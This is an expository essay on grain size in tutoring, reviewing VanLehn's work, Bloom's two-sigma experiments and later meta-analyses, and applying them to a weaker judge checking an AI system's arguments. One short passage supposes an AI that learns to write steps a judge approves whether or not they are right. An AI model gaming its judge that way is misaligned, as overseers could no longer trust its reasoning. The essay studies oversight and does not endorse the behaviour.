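# Step size in tutoring and in the checking of AI arguments

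## Grain size in tutoring, and the problem of a judge weaker than the reasoner

In tutoring, a person or a computer program teaches one student, usually while the student works on a task such as a physics problem. Tutors differ in how often they can respond. A tutor who sees only the final answer can respond once, at the end, while one who sees each line of working can respond at every line. Grain size is the amount of reasoning between one point where the tutor can respond and the next. Education researchers have measured how much students learn at different grain sizes.

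Grain size also matters when a judge, which may be a person or a model, has to decide whether an AI system's answer or argument is correct. The judge can look at the answer alone, check the argument line by line, or ask for the justification of a particular line. Unlike a tutor, who normally knows more than the student, the judge in hard cases knows less than the system it checks and has to assess reasoning it could not have produced.

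### Three grains of computer tutoring

The computer scientist Kurt VanLehn (2012), in *Intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) for online learning*, sorts computer tutors by grain size. Answer-based tutors give feedback and hints only on the final answer, which the student works out on paper and types in. Step-based tutors give feedback and hints on each step that a student normally writes down. Substep-based tutors add dialogue about the unwritten reasoning that leads to a step. An "intelligent tutoring system" is a computer tutor that helps while the student is still solving the problem, so the term covers step-based and substep-based programs. Kulik and Fletcher (2016), in *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, made such help one of their criteria for including programs in a review.

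Human tutors can work at any grain size. In a sample dialogue in VanLehn's *Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors*, a student wants the chance that an apple has a worm but no rot, and writes P(worm & rot). The tutor tells the student to check the word "rot", and the student corrects the expression.

In *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems*, VanLehn defines a step as an action in the program's interface that moves the task forward, such as typing a line of algebra but not clicking "Save". The program cannot observe the student's thinking between steps. For example, a student might go from 2.3x = 42.45 straight to x = 18.46, which involves dividing to get 18.4565… and then rounding. If the student writes 18.45 instead, a tutor that models only the whole step can mark it wrong and tell the student to look for the error, while a tutor that also models the rounding can point to the rounding.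 Designers therefore choose the grain size, and VanLehn advises them to base it on what they want to teach, since one could subdivide human reasoning down to the firing of neurons.

VanLehn treats grain size as roughly the number of inferences between interactions. A smaller grain makes errors easier to find. If a problem takes twelve inferences and one is bad, a student who hears "wrong" at the end has twelve places to look, while a student whose tutor responds after every three inferences has only three. Hints also work better with a smaller grain, because a hint has to prompt enough correct reasoning for the student to reach the next point where the tutor can respond, and it often won't if that point is many inferences away.

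### How a step-based tutor works

The tutoring system is built around a list of expected steps, including common mistakes as well as correct moves, which it holds before any student sees the problem. When the student enters a step, the program compares it with the list and uses the result to choose the hint or feedback. In VanLehn's outline, the program also uses the comparison to update its estimate of what the student can do, and it picks the next problem based on that estimate.

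Andes, a tutor for introductory college physics, immediately turns a correct step green and an incorrect one red, and gives a hint when the student clicks for one. The hints come in a fixed order, from weak to strong. In VanLehn's example, a problem about a descending elevator, the first hint points out that the elevator is slowing down. The next states the principle that a slowing object accelerates opposite to its velocity, and another applies the principle to the elevator. The last tells the student to draw the acceleration vector straight up.

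VanLehn states that all this requires experts who can solve the task in advance. They need not write out every line. An author can describe an Andes problem in formal terms and let the authoring software solve it, but the physics in that software came from people who knew physics. VanLehn illustrates the limit with two essay questions. A program can check an essay on why the sky is blue for the points that a good explanation must contain. It can help with an essay on why the blues are popular only in matters like grammar, because nobody can anticipate the steps of the argument. He mentions the "wisdom of crowds" as one possible way around this limit but does not develop the idea.

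Even in well-understood subjects, students write steps that nobody expected, and VanLehn describes different policies for handling them. The Algebra Cognitive Tutor, a widely used high-school program, treats an unrecognised step as wrong. SQL-Tutor, which teaches database queries, treats it as right, on the assumption that students sometimes find new solutions. A system could also tell the student that it does not recognise the step. The choice is a design detail in school algebra, but it would be the main difficulty for a judge of original reasoning, because treating unrecognised steps as wrong would reject every new idea and treating them as right would accept every new mistake.

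"Correct" also has a rather local meaning here. In VanLehn's usage, a step is incorrect if the tutor ought to comment on it to meet its teaching goals. This caused difficulty for Sherlock, a program that trained technicians to find faults in aircraft electronics, when instructors at two Air Force bases disagreed about which repairs were correct because one base put more weight on time and the other on the cost of parts. A tutor can use a standard set by its instructors, but someone who must decide whether a proof holds cannot.

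Hints and feedback are kinds of scaffolding, temporary help that lets learners do what they cannot yet do alone and that the tutor withdraws as they improve. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky called the tasks a learner can do with help but not alone the zone of proximal development. Step-based tutoring depends on keeping students in that zone, and part of this work happens before tutoring begins, when instructors design the steps. VanLehn (2008) writes in *What does the Interaction Plateau imply for Lifelong Learning Companions?* that instructors design steps so that an ideal student can just bridge each one. *Interaction plateau*, an entry in the wiki of the learning-research centre LearnLab, describes a less demanding design in which most students can derive every step by the end of their homework.

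### One physics problem at three grains

A worked example in VanLehn's *What Do Human Tutors Do?* contains a mistake. The problem is to find the ground-level speed of a roller coaster that starts at rest 200 metres up and runs down a frictionless track. The solution correctly sets the coaster's potential energy at the top equal to its kinetic energy at the bottom, but it gives the kinetic energy as mv² instead of ½mv².

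| Line | Printed solution | Correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | E₁ = mgh | E₁ = mgh |
| 2 | E₂ = mv² | E₂ = ½mv² |
| 3 | E₁ = E₂ | E₁ = E₂ |
| 4 | mgh = mv² | mgh = ½mv² |
| 5 | gh = v² | 2gh = v² |
| 6 | v = √(9.8 × 200) = 44.7 m/s | v = √(2 × 9.8 × 200) = 62.6 m/s |

There is a second, smaller error in line 6. The square root of 9.8 × 200 is 44.3, but rounding gravity up to 10 gives the printed 44.7. The missing factor of one half matters more, because it makes the speed almost 30 percent too low.

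Suppose a student hands this in. An answer check compares 44.7 with 62.6 and shows that there is a mistake, but the student still has to search six lines to find it. A tutor who sees only the answer can do little better, though a physicist might notice that it is off by a factor close to √2 and guess that a factor of one half is missing.

A step check passes line 1 and stops at line 2, which tells the student that the expression for kinetic energy is wrong. With immediate feedback, the student would learn this before using the expression in later lines. If the tutor instead waited and marked all six lines against its list, it would also mark lines 4, 5 and 6 wrong, even though lines 4 and 5 follow from what came before. The tutor needs the list to match a line against the right answer, but not to check that the line follows from the previous one.

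A question about the reasoning behind line 2 would ask where the expression for kinetic energy comes from. Without friction, the coaster reaches the same speed as an object dropped straight down from the same height, so the student can work with a simple fall. An object falling from rest gains speed evenly, so its average speed is half its final speed, or v/2, which is where the ½ comes from. The fall lasts v/g seconds, so the height is (v/2) × (v/g), or v²/2g, and multiplying by mg gives mgh = ½mv². The tutor already knew that line 2 was wrong. By asking for this explanation, the tutor learns whether the student merely dropped a symbol or has a gap in understanding that will show up again in the next problem.

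A judge who can do algebra and use a calculator but has never studied physics cannot check the answer on the same page, because this judge has no 62.6 to compare it with. Going line by line, the judge confirms that line 4 follows from the first three, that the m's cancel in line 5, and that line 6 takes a square root. The calculator then shows 44.3 where the page has 44.7. So the judge catches an error of less than half a metre per second but misses one of about 18. Checking the units would not reveal the larger error, because mv² has the units of energy too.

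This judge can check line 2 only when somebody spells out the reasoning behind it. The averaging argument uses only school arithmetic and the fact that falling objects gain speed evenly. The expert tutor learned nothing new about whether the solution was right by asking a question below the level of the written step, but such a question gives the judge the first real chance to find out. This is one small case, and it assumes that the judge thinks to ask about line 2 and gets an honest derivation back. Still, it suggests that the useful grain size depends on who is checking.

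### How researchers measure what a tutor adds

Experiments on tutoring usually compare test scores between groups of students, and different experiments use different tests. To put the results on one scale, researchers compute an effect size:

effect size = (mean of the tutored group − mean of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their mean. Researchers estimate it from the comparison group or from both groups together. Coe (2002), in *It's the Effect Size, Stupid*, describes an experiment in which 38 children heard a story and answered 20 questions about it, half at nine in the morning and half at three in the afternoon. The afternoon group averaged 17.9 and the morning group 15.2, with a standard deviation of 3.3. Dividing the difference of 2.7 by 3.3 gives an effect size of about 0.8.

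If scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, an effect size converts directly into a percentile. The average student in the treated group scores above 62 percent of the comparison group at an effect size of 0.3, above 79 percent at 0.8, and above 98 percent at 2.0. Coe warns that these conversions are very sensitive to departures from the normal shape. All three values appear in the debate over tutoring. People long believed that answer-based programs had an effect size of about 0.3 and, after a 1984 article by the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom, that human tutors had one of 2.0. A 2011 review by VanLehn put both human tutors and step-based systems near 0.8.

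The size of the effect in the story experiment is uncertain because each group had only 19 children. The standard formula gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.14 to 1.46, so the effect could be barely noticeable or very large. Many tutoring experiments have samples about this small.

### What changes when the judge knows less

VanLehn uses the word "tutor" only for adults who are expert in what they teach. In his account, they are good at spotting where a student's work differs from what they would have done, but much less good at working out why the student went wrong. The strength of human tutoring, on this account, comes from having one's own solution to compare with the student's, and a computer tutor uses its list of expected steps in the same way. A judge who could not have produced the reasoning has neither a solution nor a list of steps to compare it with.

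A weaker judge may still be able to check a stronger reasoner, because checking an answer can take less knowledge than producing it. Someone with no idea how to factor 8,051 can confirm in a minute that it equals 83 × 97. It is an open question how much AI reasoning can be made checkable in this way, by splitting an argument into steps that the judge can follow. Instructors choose steps to suit their class, but nobody has done this for the judge. An AI system that writes out its argument may therefore take a step that is small for the system but too large for the judge.

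Splitting an argument into smaller steps also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If the mistakes are independent, a judge who rules correctly on 99 percent of steps will get every step of a hundred-step argument right only about 37 percent of the time.

The judge's sense of having followed the argument is not a reliable sign of understanding. VanLehn reports a study of students who commented on their understanding as they studied worked examples. Among students who went on to learn poorly, 85 percent of these comments were positive, compared with 54 percent among those who learned well. A judge faced with an argument beyond its ability may well overestimate its understanding in the same way.

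The judge also cannot count on the reasoner to be candid. VanLehn describes students gaming step-by-step feedback by guessing rapidly until the program accepts a step, or by clicking through the hints until the last one reveals the step. An AI system that learns from a judge's approval could likewise learn to write steps that get approved, whether or not they are right.

Success also means something different in the two settings. A tutor succeeds if the student can later do the task without help, while a judge succeeds if the verdict is right, whether or not the judge learns anything. Novice tutors sometimes prompt too much, and VanLehn notes that the extra prompting reduces both errors and learning. Help with that effect is bad for a student but would be acceptable for a judge.

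## Bloom's two-sigma experiments

The estimate of 2.0 standard deviations for human tutors comes from a single essay, Bloom's *The 2 Sigma Problem* (1984), in which "sigma" means standard deviation. If tutors normally had an effect that large, step-based programs would be missing most of the benefit of a human tutor, and designers would have good reason to look for it in finer-grained tutoring. The details of what students received in these experiments are therefore important.

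Two doctoral students at the University of Chicago, not Bloom, ran the experiments for their dissertations: Anania's *The Effects of Quality of Instruction on the Cognitive and Affective Learning of Students* (1981) and Burke's *Students' Potential for Learning Contrasted Under Tutorial and Group Approaches to Instruction* (1980).

### Three ways to teach an unfamiliar topic

The education researcher Paul von Hippel (2024) went back to both dissertations in *Two-Sigma Tutoring*. Fourth and fifth graders, aged about nine to eleven, learned probability, and eighth graders, aged about thirteen or fourteen, learned cartography. Anania and Burke picked these topics because the students did not know them yet. They assigned students at random to three kinds of teaching, and Bloom reports that the groups started with similar aptitude scores, school achievement and attitudes. The teaching took eleven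 periods over three weeks. *Bloom's famous 2 sigma tutoring paper is incredibly misleading*, by the assessment organisation No More Marking, draws on one of the dissertations and reports 40-minute lessons and a couple of hundred students in total.

In the conventional class, one teacher taught about 30 students and gave periodic tests for marks. The second group had a class of the same size, usually the same teacher, and the same tests, but used mastery learning, in which students take a test at the end of each unit and move on only when they reach a set score. Those who fall short review what they missed and then take another test with new questions. The third group had tutors and followed the same cycle of tests, corrections and retests.

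Bloom's essay is about one-to-one tutoring, but many of the tutored students shared a tutor. According to VanLehn's 2011 review, in a passage that the blog Isegoria reprints, the two dissertations contain six experiments, and only one, Anania's third, used one-to-one tutoring. In the other five, a tutor worked with three students at a time. No More Marking attributes some of this sharing to a shortage of tutors, which led the experimenter to put students in threes in two of the grades. The one-to-one experiment had an effect size of 1.95 and the others also came close to 2.0, so having a tutor to oneself does not seem to have made much difference.

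Bloom reported that the average mastery student scored higher than 84 percent of the conventional class. About 90 percent of tutored students and about 70 percent of mastery students reached a level that only the top fifth of the conventional class reached. Students spent 65 percent of lesson time on task in the conventional class, 75 percent under mastery learning, and more than 90 percent with a tutor.

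Bloom thought most societies could not afford a tutor for every child, so his "2 sigma problem" was to find methods of group teaching that worked as well as tutoring. Another of his students, Leyton, got fairly close with high-school classes in algebra and French. These classes spent the first week relearning the course's prerequisites, then used mastery learning, and after 10 to 12 weeks scored about 1.6 standard deviations above the control group.

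### Splitting the two sigmas

The mastery classes had no tutors, so their results show how much of the two-sigma gain students could make without one. Three accounts of the dissertations give slightly different figures. *Efficacy of a Computer Tutor that Models Expert Human Tutors* (Olney, D'Mello and colleagues, 2025) uses the average effects from the two studies, while the other two accounts give rounder numbers.

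| Account | Mastery learning over conventional class | Added by tutors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| von Hippel | 1.1 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| Kulik and Fletcher | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Olney and colleagues | 1.06 | 0.85 | 1.91 |

On any of these accounts, at least half of the effect was present without a tutor. An effect of 0.85 sigma is still large for three weeks, but it is less than half of two sigmas.

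The third column shows what tutors added to mastery learning. As Kulik and Fletcher point out, neither Anania nor Burke tested tutoring alone, and the column gives the effect of tutoring alone only if the effects of tutoring and mastery learning add up. The effects might overlap, since a good tutor catches during the lesson some of the mistakes that a quiz would catch afterwards. Tutoring without retests would then have an effect larger than 0.85. The effect would be smaller if tutors did their best work when they could see from a failed quiz what to correct. To find out, an experimenter has to vary mastery learning and tutoring separately, as a 2026 trial did with mastery learning and AI help.

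Bloom knew that the tutored students also took retests but thought it unimportant, because "the need for corrective work under tutoring is very small". Von Hippel found otherwise in Anania's data. Tutored students scored 11 percentage points higher on the retest than on the first quiz in week one, 20 points higher in week two and 30 in week three. Some of this gain may be due to chance, since only students with low first scores had to take a retest, and such students tend to do better the second time anyway. But a rise of 30 points is hard to explain that way. It suggests that many tutored students finished the lessons with gaps in their knowledge that the corrective work then filled.

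Mastery learning gives coarse feedback, because the teacher responds only once per unit, after several lessons, whereas even an answer-based program responds after every problem. The conventional class took the same first quizzes but did not correct its mistakes or take a retest, so the comparison is between coarse feedback and very little feedback. It still shows that students could gain a lot without anyone following their reasoning line by line.

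### The disagreement over pass marks

VanLehn argues instead that a higher passing standard alone could account for the tutored students' advantage over the mastery classes. He writes, citing Anania's dissertation, that students in the mastery classes needed 80 percent to pass a unit, while tutored students needed 90 percent. Von Hippel, however, writes that tutored students needed 80 percent in Anania's study and 90 percent in Burke's.

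The accounts contradict each other only on the passing mark for Anania's tutored students, which VanLehn gives as 90 percent and von Hippel as 80. Both give 90 percent for Burke's tutored students, and von Hippel does not give a separate mark for the mastery classes. Olney and colleagues follow VanLehn. VanLehn's page reference supports his figure, but von Hippel also worked from the dissertation, and the published accounts do not settle which figure is correct.

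The higher pass mark probably matters less than VanLehn suggests. Olney and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (a study that pools results from many others) in which raising the pass mark from 80 to 90 percent had almost no effect on learning. Nintil's *On Bloom's two sigma problem*, a review of this literature, describes a 1990 meta-analysis by Kulik and colleagues in which stricter pass marks did help, with the biggest difference between marks of 81 to 90 percent and marks above 90. A mark of exactly 90 is at the top of the lower range, so some effect is possible. But mastery learning as a whole had an average effect of 0.52 in the 1990 analysis, and it is hard to see how raising the pass mark by ten points could produce an effect of 0.9.

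### What else the tutored students received

The tutors were undergraduates studying education, not the master teachers that some readers of Bloom's essay have imagined. They met the experimenter for training every day for a week before teaching began. Von Hippel says they learned how to give feedback, ask leading questions, summarise often, praise progress and "take a step-by-step approach". Anania and Burke did not give this training to the classroom teachers, so their results cannot separate the effect of tutoring from the effect of the training. In most research, training tutors makes little difference. Olney and colleagues cite average effects of 0.41 for trained tutors and 0.36 for untrained ones, but Von Hippel thinks the training in Anania and Burke's experiments may have been exceptional.

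Tutored students also got more teaching. Bloom writes that all three groups had the same amount of instruction apart from the corrective work, and Burke put the difference between tutored students and the conventional class at about an hour a week. If Burke's eleven lessons over three weeks were 40 minutes each, they came to roughly two and a half hours a week, so the tutored students had about 40 percent more time.

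Finally, tutoring replaced class for these topics in Anania and Burke's experiments, whereas most school tutoring today is added to ordinary lessons. Von Hippel cites a 1982 meta-analysis by Cohen, Kulik and Kulik in which tutoring was about 50 percent more effective when it replaced class teaching.

### Why narrow tests give large effects

The students took a test on exactly what they had spent three weeks learning, a topic none of them had known before. Almost any good teaching appears to have a large effect on such a test. Suppose a state mathematics test has 50 questions, two of them on probability, and its scores have a standard deviation of 10 questions. If tutoring helps a student answer both probability questions correctly instead of neither, the student's score rises by two questions, an effect size of 0.2. On a test of probability alone, the same tutoring could take the student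 from near zero to full marks.

In Cohen, Kulik and Kulik's analysis of human tutoring, the average effect was 0.84 on narrow tests that the researchers had written themselves and 0.27 on broader standardized tests. Anania's and Burke's tutors in the Chicago experiments added almost exactly 0.84, so their result was ordinary for studies with the same kind of test. Olney and colleagues note that the 0.84 comes from studies in which the tutors were children, which makes the comparison even less favorable to the Chicago tutors.

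Mastery learning has the same problem. In the 1990 meta-analysis that Nintil describes, its average effect was about 0.5 on tests written by teachers or experimenters and only 0.08 on standardized tests. An earlier review by Robert Slavin included only studies he considered better designed and found almost no effect, though other reviewers disputed his selection.

Anania and Burke also tested their students straight after the teaching, so nobody knows how much the students remembered a few months later. Olney and colleagues' own experiment gives some idea of how quickly such gains can shrink. Over nine weeks, 34 tenth graders learned biology from a computer program and from human tutors who knew the subject but were not expert tutors. The human tutors had an effect of 0.66 on a test straight after each session and 0.39 on a test one to two weeks later. The program's effect fell by about as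 much, from 0.71 to 0.36.

### Other estimates of human tutoring

Better evidence than Bloom's already existed when he wrote. Cohen, Kulik and Kulik had pooled 65 studies two years earlier, and only one, a dissertation with 32 tutored students, had reported a two-sigma effect. Von Hippel gives the average effect as 0.33, while Kulik and Fletcher give it as 0.40, and neither explains the difference. James Kulik worked on both the 1982 analysis and the later review with Fletcher, which is some reason to prefer 0.40, but both figures are far below 2.0.

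Bloom's essay itself contains an estimate of 0.40 for the effect of tutoring. It appears in his table of teaching methods, which he adapted from one by Herbert Walberg. Bloom put "tutorial instruction" at the top with 2.00, the result of two dissertations, and listed the 0.40 further down as "peer and cross-age remedial tutoring". Von Hippel objects that Walberg's label was simply "tutoring". Bloom may have had a reason for the change, since Kulik and Fletcher describe the 65 studies in the 1982 analysis as studies of peer tutoring, and Walberg's number may rest on the same research.

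Later reviews found effects similar to those in older ones. Kulik and Fletcher list five meta-analyses of human tutoring with a median effect of 0.40; the highest was VanLehn's 0.79. Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan (2020), in *The Impressive Effects of Tutoring on PreK-12 Learning*, pooled 96 randomized experiments, mostly on tutoring that supplemented class teaching, and found an average effect of 0.37. Teachers and trained school staff were more effective tutors than volunteers and parents. According to von Hippel, none of the 96 experiments produced a two-sigma effect. A later version of the analysis, with 89 trials, found an average of 0.29.

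*What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?* (Kraft, Schueler and Falken, 2024) pools 265 randomized trials, the largest collection so far. The average effect is 0.42 overall, but it is smaller in larger programmes, going from 0.55 for those with fewer than 100 students to 0.32 for 100 to 399, 0.25 for 400 to 999, and 0.14 for 1,000 or more. Most of the trials were small. For American programmes that used standardized tests, the kind a school district would care about, the estimates are 0.21 for 400 to 999 students and 0.16 for 1,000 or more. The last figure is uncertain because only nine of the 265 trials were that large.

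In this collection, the choice of test mattered less than one would expect from Cohen, Kulik and Kulik's numbers. When Kraft and colleagues excluded researcher-designed tests, the overall average fell by only 0.07. The two calculations are not quite comparable, because dropping one kind of test from a pool changes the average by less than the difference between the two kinds. Even so, the average fell much more steeply as programme size increased.

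Recent national and city programmes, which Kraft and colleagues collected separately because they were not randomized, had even smaller effects. In Nashville, which tutored more than 4,000 students, reading scores rose by 0.09 and mathematics scores did not rise. Britain's National Tutoring Programme had effects of 0.06 in mathematics and 0.03 in English for younger students, and none for those in years 10 and 11. Auditors in Victoria, Australia, found no significant effect from a statewide scheme.

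Part of the explanation is that students in large programmes get less tutoring, often in bigger groups. According to Education Week (2025), research supports at least three sessions a week, one-to-one or in very small groups, for about 50 hours over a semester. The interim report of a large randomized trial by the University of Chicago Education Lab (2025) found that school tutoring works on average but that students get far less of it than they need for the full benefit. THE Journal's *You've Paid for Tutoring. Here's How to Make Sure It Works* (2025) describes a study of several districts in which the biggest gain, about three and a half months of learning, came in a New Mexico district where students had more than 2,000 minutes of tutoring a year, which is still only about 33 hours. Kraft and colleagues also suspect that small programmes pick the students who stand to gain most, and they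 cannot rule out that researchers are less likely to publish small trials that found nothing.

### Whether a third of a standard deviation is small

Von Hippel calls the effects of the Chicago experiments "real and remarkable" and the experiments small but well designed. He objects that readers credit tutoring alone for gains on a specialised test that came from a mixture of tutoring, training, extra time and retesting. He estimates from the wider evidence that an intense, well-designed programme typically raises scores on broad tests by about a third of a standard deviation. One such programme, Saga, gives each pair of Chicago high-school students a tutor for 45 minutes a day, at $3,500 to $4,300 per student per year. It raised mathematics scores by between 0.16 and 0.37 standard deviations.

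Matthew Steinberg, who directs research at Accelerate, which studies and supports tutoring programmes, replied to von Hippel in Education Next's *To Address Pandemic Learning Loss, Evidence Points to Tutoring*. Steinberg agrees that two sigmas is "a vast overstatement" but worries that debunking it will put schools off the best method they have. He compares tutoring's average effect of 0.29 in the 89 trials with the effects of other methods: 0.13 to 0.20 for smaller classes, 0.06 to 0.16 for teaching during school holidays, 0.08 to 0.09 for summer school, and about 0.05 for a longer school day or year. Loeb and Robinson, in *Tutoring*, also start from 0.29 and call the improvement large.

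Steinberg is right that an effect far below two sigmas can still be unusually good for a school. Nintil gives the average effect in 141 large randomized trials in education as 0.06 sigma, so even the 0.16 that Kraft and colleagues estimate for large tutoring programmes is more than twice that average. Kraft (2020) warns that unrealistic targets can lead funders to pass over programmes with modest but dependable gains. Steinberg is less convincing when he compares tutoring with other methods, because his average for tutoring comes largely from small trials, while schools apply the other methods to everyone. At 0.16, tutoring falls within his range for smaller classes, and it may cost more or less than smaller classes depending on how many students need it.

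Converting effect sizes into months of learning doesn't resolve the question, because students' scores grow at different rates in different subjects and grades, so the same effect size can equal a few months or a year. Steinberg equates an effect size of 0.29 with about four months for a typical elementary student, while Kraft and colleagues equate 0.3 to 0.4 with a year of reading progress in the upper elementary grades.

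### What the two-sigma result can support

The Chicago experiments are good evidence that tutoring and retests together can, within three weeks, bring most students to a level in a new, narrow topic that few reach in an ordinary class. They also support Bloom's hope that group teaching could do much better, since the mastery classes achieved at least half of the gain with one teacher for 30 students. They don't show that tutoring alone would produce a two-sigma gain, so that figure is a poor target for a computer program that adds tutoring without the retests.

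The experiments provide even less evidence about grain size. Anania and Burke never varied how often tutors responded or how closely they followed a student's reasoning, so the 0.8 to 0.9 standard deviations that tutors added could come from attention to each step, from the coaching the tutors received, or from students working for more of the lesson. A fair comparison needs groups that learn the same material and take the same test but receive help that differs mainly in grain size.

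## VanLehn's 2011 review of answer-based, step-based and human tutoring

In *The Relative Effectiveness of Human Tutoring, Intelligent Tutoring Systems, and Other Tutoring Systems* (2011), VanLehn reviewed comparisons of this kind to test the common belief that students learn more as the grain size of tutoring gets smaller. According to VanLehn, people expected an effect of 0.3 standard deviations from answer-based programs, 1.0 from intelligent tutoring systems and 2.0 from adult human tutors, each measured against teaching the same content without a tutor.

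Kulik and Fletcher trace the 0.3 to a 1991 meta-analysis of 165 studies by Chen-Lin Kulik and James Kulik. They trace the 1.0 to a 1995 article by John Anderson and colleagues, who built the Cognitive Tutors at Carnegie Mellon University, and the 2.0 to Bloom. The three numbers therefore come from separate sets of studies, with different students and tests.

### Why a smaller grain should help

VanLehn's case for the belief begins with what makes human tutors effective. People have credited their detailed diagnosis of errors, choice of tasks, sophisticated strategies, broad knowledge and ability to motivate. After summarising about 20 studies, VanLehn rates the evidence for all of these as weak. He finds strong evidence only for hints and feedback, which computer tutors also give. If human tutors are still better, it could be because they can step in more often. VanLehn calls this the interaction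 granularity hypothesis.

VanLehn reasons that a short chain of inferences is easier to debug and that a hint is more likely to help the student finish it. *Intelligent Tutoring Systems and Learning Outcomes* (Ma, Adesope and colleagues, 2014) quotes his remark that answer-based programs usually let students quit after several failed attempts because the help is so weak. Students working with a human tutor, by contrast, often talk aloud, so the tutor can intervene "at almost every inference" (VanLehn, 2008, *The Interaction Plateau*).

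Suppose, for illustration, that a student gets each inference right 90 percent of the time. The student will then get a chain of twelve inferences right only 28 percent of the time, and a chain of three 73 percent of the time. Cutting the chain from three inferences to one raises this to 90 percent, a smaller improvement. One can therefore accept VanLehn's mechanism and still expect the gains to shrink as the steps get smaller.

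### The ten comparisons

VanLehn sorted instruction into five types: no tutoring, answer-based, step-based, substep-based and human. He found at least one experimental result comparing each of the ten possible pairs. Students who received no tutoring might still read a textbook or attend a class on the same content. In the table, which VanLehn included in his 2012 slides, a positive number means that the type named first did better. The last column shows the share of results that were statistically reliable, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them.

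| Comparison | Number of effects | Mean effect | Share reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-based over no tutoring | 165 | 0.31 | 40% |
| Step-based over no tutoring | 28 | 0.76 | 68% |
| Substep-based over no tutoring | 26 | 0.40 | 54% |
| Human over no tutoring | 10 | 0.79 | 80% |
| Step-based over answer-based | 2 | 0.40 | 50% |
| Substep-based over answer-based | 6 | 0.32 | 33% |
| Human over answer-based | 1 | −0.04 | 0% |
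| Substep-based over step-based | 11 | 0.16 | 0% |
| Human over step-based | 10 | 0.21 | 30% |
| Human over substep-based | 5 | −0.12 | 0% |

Human tutoring had an effect size of 0.79, well below 2.0, and step-based programs had one of 0.76. VanLehn concluded that students learn more when tutoring addresses each step instead of only the answer, but that dividing the steps further adds little. He calls this the interaction plateau and writes it as human = substep = step > answer > none.

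LearnLab draws two predictions from the hypothesis. The first is that reading a textbook, watching a video and solving problems with feedback only on the answer should all be less effective than step-based instruction. The second, which LearnLab calls counter-intuitive, is that a tutor who gets the student to supply every inference in a long line of reasoning should be no more effective than a step-based program.

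VanLehn's abstract gives 0.76 as the effect of intelligent tutoring systems in general and describes them as "nearly as effective as human tutoring", but 0.76 is the mean for step-based systems only. Intelligent tutoring systems also include substep-based ones, and Kulik and Fletcher put the average over all 54 comparisons at 0.58. The Hechinger Report's *How machine based tutoring could disrupt human tutors* extends the error by reporting that step-based, substep-based and human tutoring all cluster around 0.75, although VanLehn's mean for substep-based systems against no tutoring was 0.40.

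### How much better steps are than answers

Measured against no tutoring, the mean effect of step-based programs was 0.45 higher than that of answer-based ones. This is the largest rise in the table and the main support for the claim that grain size matters at all. But the answer-based figures, 165 effects with a mean of 0.31, are Kulik and Kulik's, since both numbers match their 1991 meta-analysis. The rise of 0.45 is therefore a difference between an older set of studies and a newer one.

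Other researchers have found similar effects for answer-based computer instruction. Kulik and Fletcher cite a 1994 review of twelve meta-analyses with a median effect of 0.38, and a 2011 review in which the fourteen meta-analyses limited to such instruction had a median of 0.26. But VanLehn's answer-based and step-based studies may not have used comparable tests. In Kulik and Fletcher's own review, intelligent tutoring systems had an average effect of 0.73 on tests written locally by researchers or teachers and 0.13 on standardized tests. With those effects, a set of studies in which 30 percent used local tests and 70 percent used standardized ones would average 0.31. A different mix of tests alone could therefore make equally good programs look about as far apart as VanLehn's answer-based and step-based ones. There is no evidence that the 165 studies had this mix, but the possibility makes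 the difference between 0.31 and 0.76 weak evidence that step-based programs teach better.

Experiments that compare both types directly avoid this problem, because all their students take the same test. VanLehn had only two such results comparing step-based with answer-based programs. Their effect sizes averaged 0.40, and one was reliable. Six more results compared substep-based programs with answer-based ones, and one compared human tutors with answer-based programs. Across all nine results, the average effect size was 0.30, and three were reliable. Like the indirect evidence, the direct evidence favors tutoring that works at a finer level than the answer, but the effect is smaller and the experiments are few.

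Ma and colleagues found a larger advantage for intelligent tutoring systems over other computer-based instruction: 0.57 standard deviations across 15 studies with 1,034 students (95 percent confidence interval 0.34 to 0.79). This makes it hard to attribute the advantage of intelligent systems over older programs to researchers' choice of tests.

It is less clear that grain size causes the advantage. Ma and colleagues define an intelligent tutoring system as one that builds a detailed model of what the student knows and adapts to it, so some answer-based programs qualify. Ten of their studies tested systems that gave no feedback on responses. The average effect in those studies was 0.54, compared with 0.42 in the 86 studies of systems that gave feedback. The difference was not reliable, but the theory of grain size gives no reason to expect systems without feedback to do so well. When Ma and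 colleagues reread the ten studies, they found that each system adapted mainly by choosing tasks to suit the individual student. Step-based programs often do this too, so their advantage over answer-based programs may come partly from setting better problems.

### Why substep-based systems look weak

Compared with no tutoring, substep-based systems had an effect size of 0.40 and step-based systems 0.76, which suggests that finer-grained dialogue makes tutoring less effective. In the eleven direct comparisons, however, substep-based systems did better by 0.16, so the two estimates of the difference are 0.52 apart.

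The indirect estimate depends on a subtraction:

step − substep = (step − no tutoring) − (substep − no tutoring)

The "no tutoring" terms cancel only if "no tutoring" means the same thing in both sets of experiments. Suppose students score 0 after ordinary teaching, 0.35 after studying a very good text, and 0.65 after working with either kind of tutor. An experimenter who compares a step-based tutor with ordinary teaching will find an effect of 0.65, while one who compares a substep-based tutor with the good text will find 0.30. The step-based tutor then looks twice as effective, although students learn equally well from both.

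Kulik and Fletcher argue that this happened in VanLehn's review. Several experiments on substep-based systems used demanding comparison groups to test whether the dialogue itself helped. In some, the comparison students read text taken from the tutoring program, so they got much of the same explanation without the conversation. In others, they watched recordings of other students' tutoring sessions. Kulik and Fletcher found six reports of this kind, all on substep-based systems, with a median effect of 0.24.

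They then looked only at studies whose comparison groups had conventional teaching. Step-based systems had an average effect of 0.60 in 41 studies, and substep-based systems 0.63 in nine. The apparent weakness of substep-based systems had disappeared, though nine studies are not many. The 0.60 for step-based systems is also lower than VanLehn's 0.76.

In a note to his review, VanLehn mentions two experiments in which students who only read a text written by the experimenters learned as much as students who had a tutor. He is not sure why, but suggests that the readers were less tired, since they finished much sooner and did not have to write essays.

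### Human tutors against step-based programs

VanLehn's 0.79 for human tutors is the average of only ten effects, including one of 1.95 from Anania's one-to-one experiment, which combined tutoring with mastery learning. Kulik and Fletcher report that the figure falls to 0.68 without that experiment. They call both figures medians, whereas VanLehn gives 0.79 as a mean, but the correction is about right for a mean too, since removing the 1.95 leaves a mean of 0.66.

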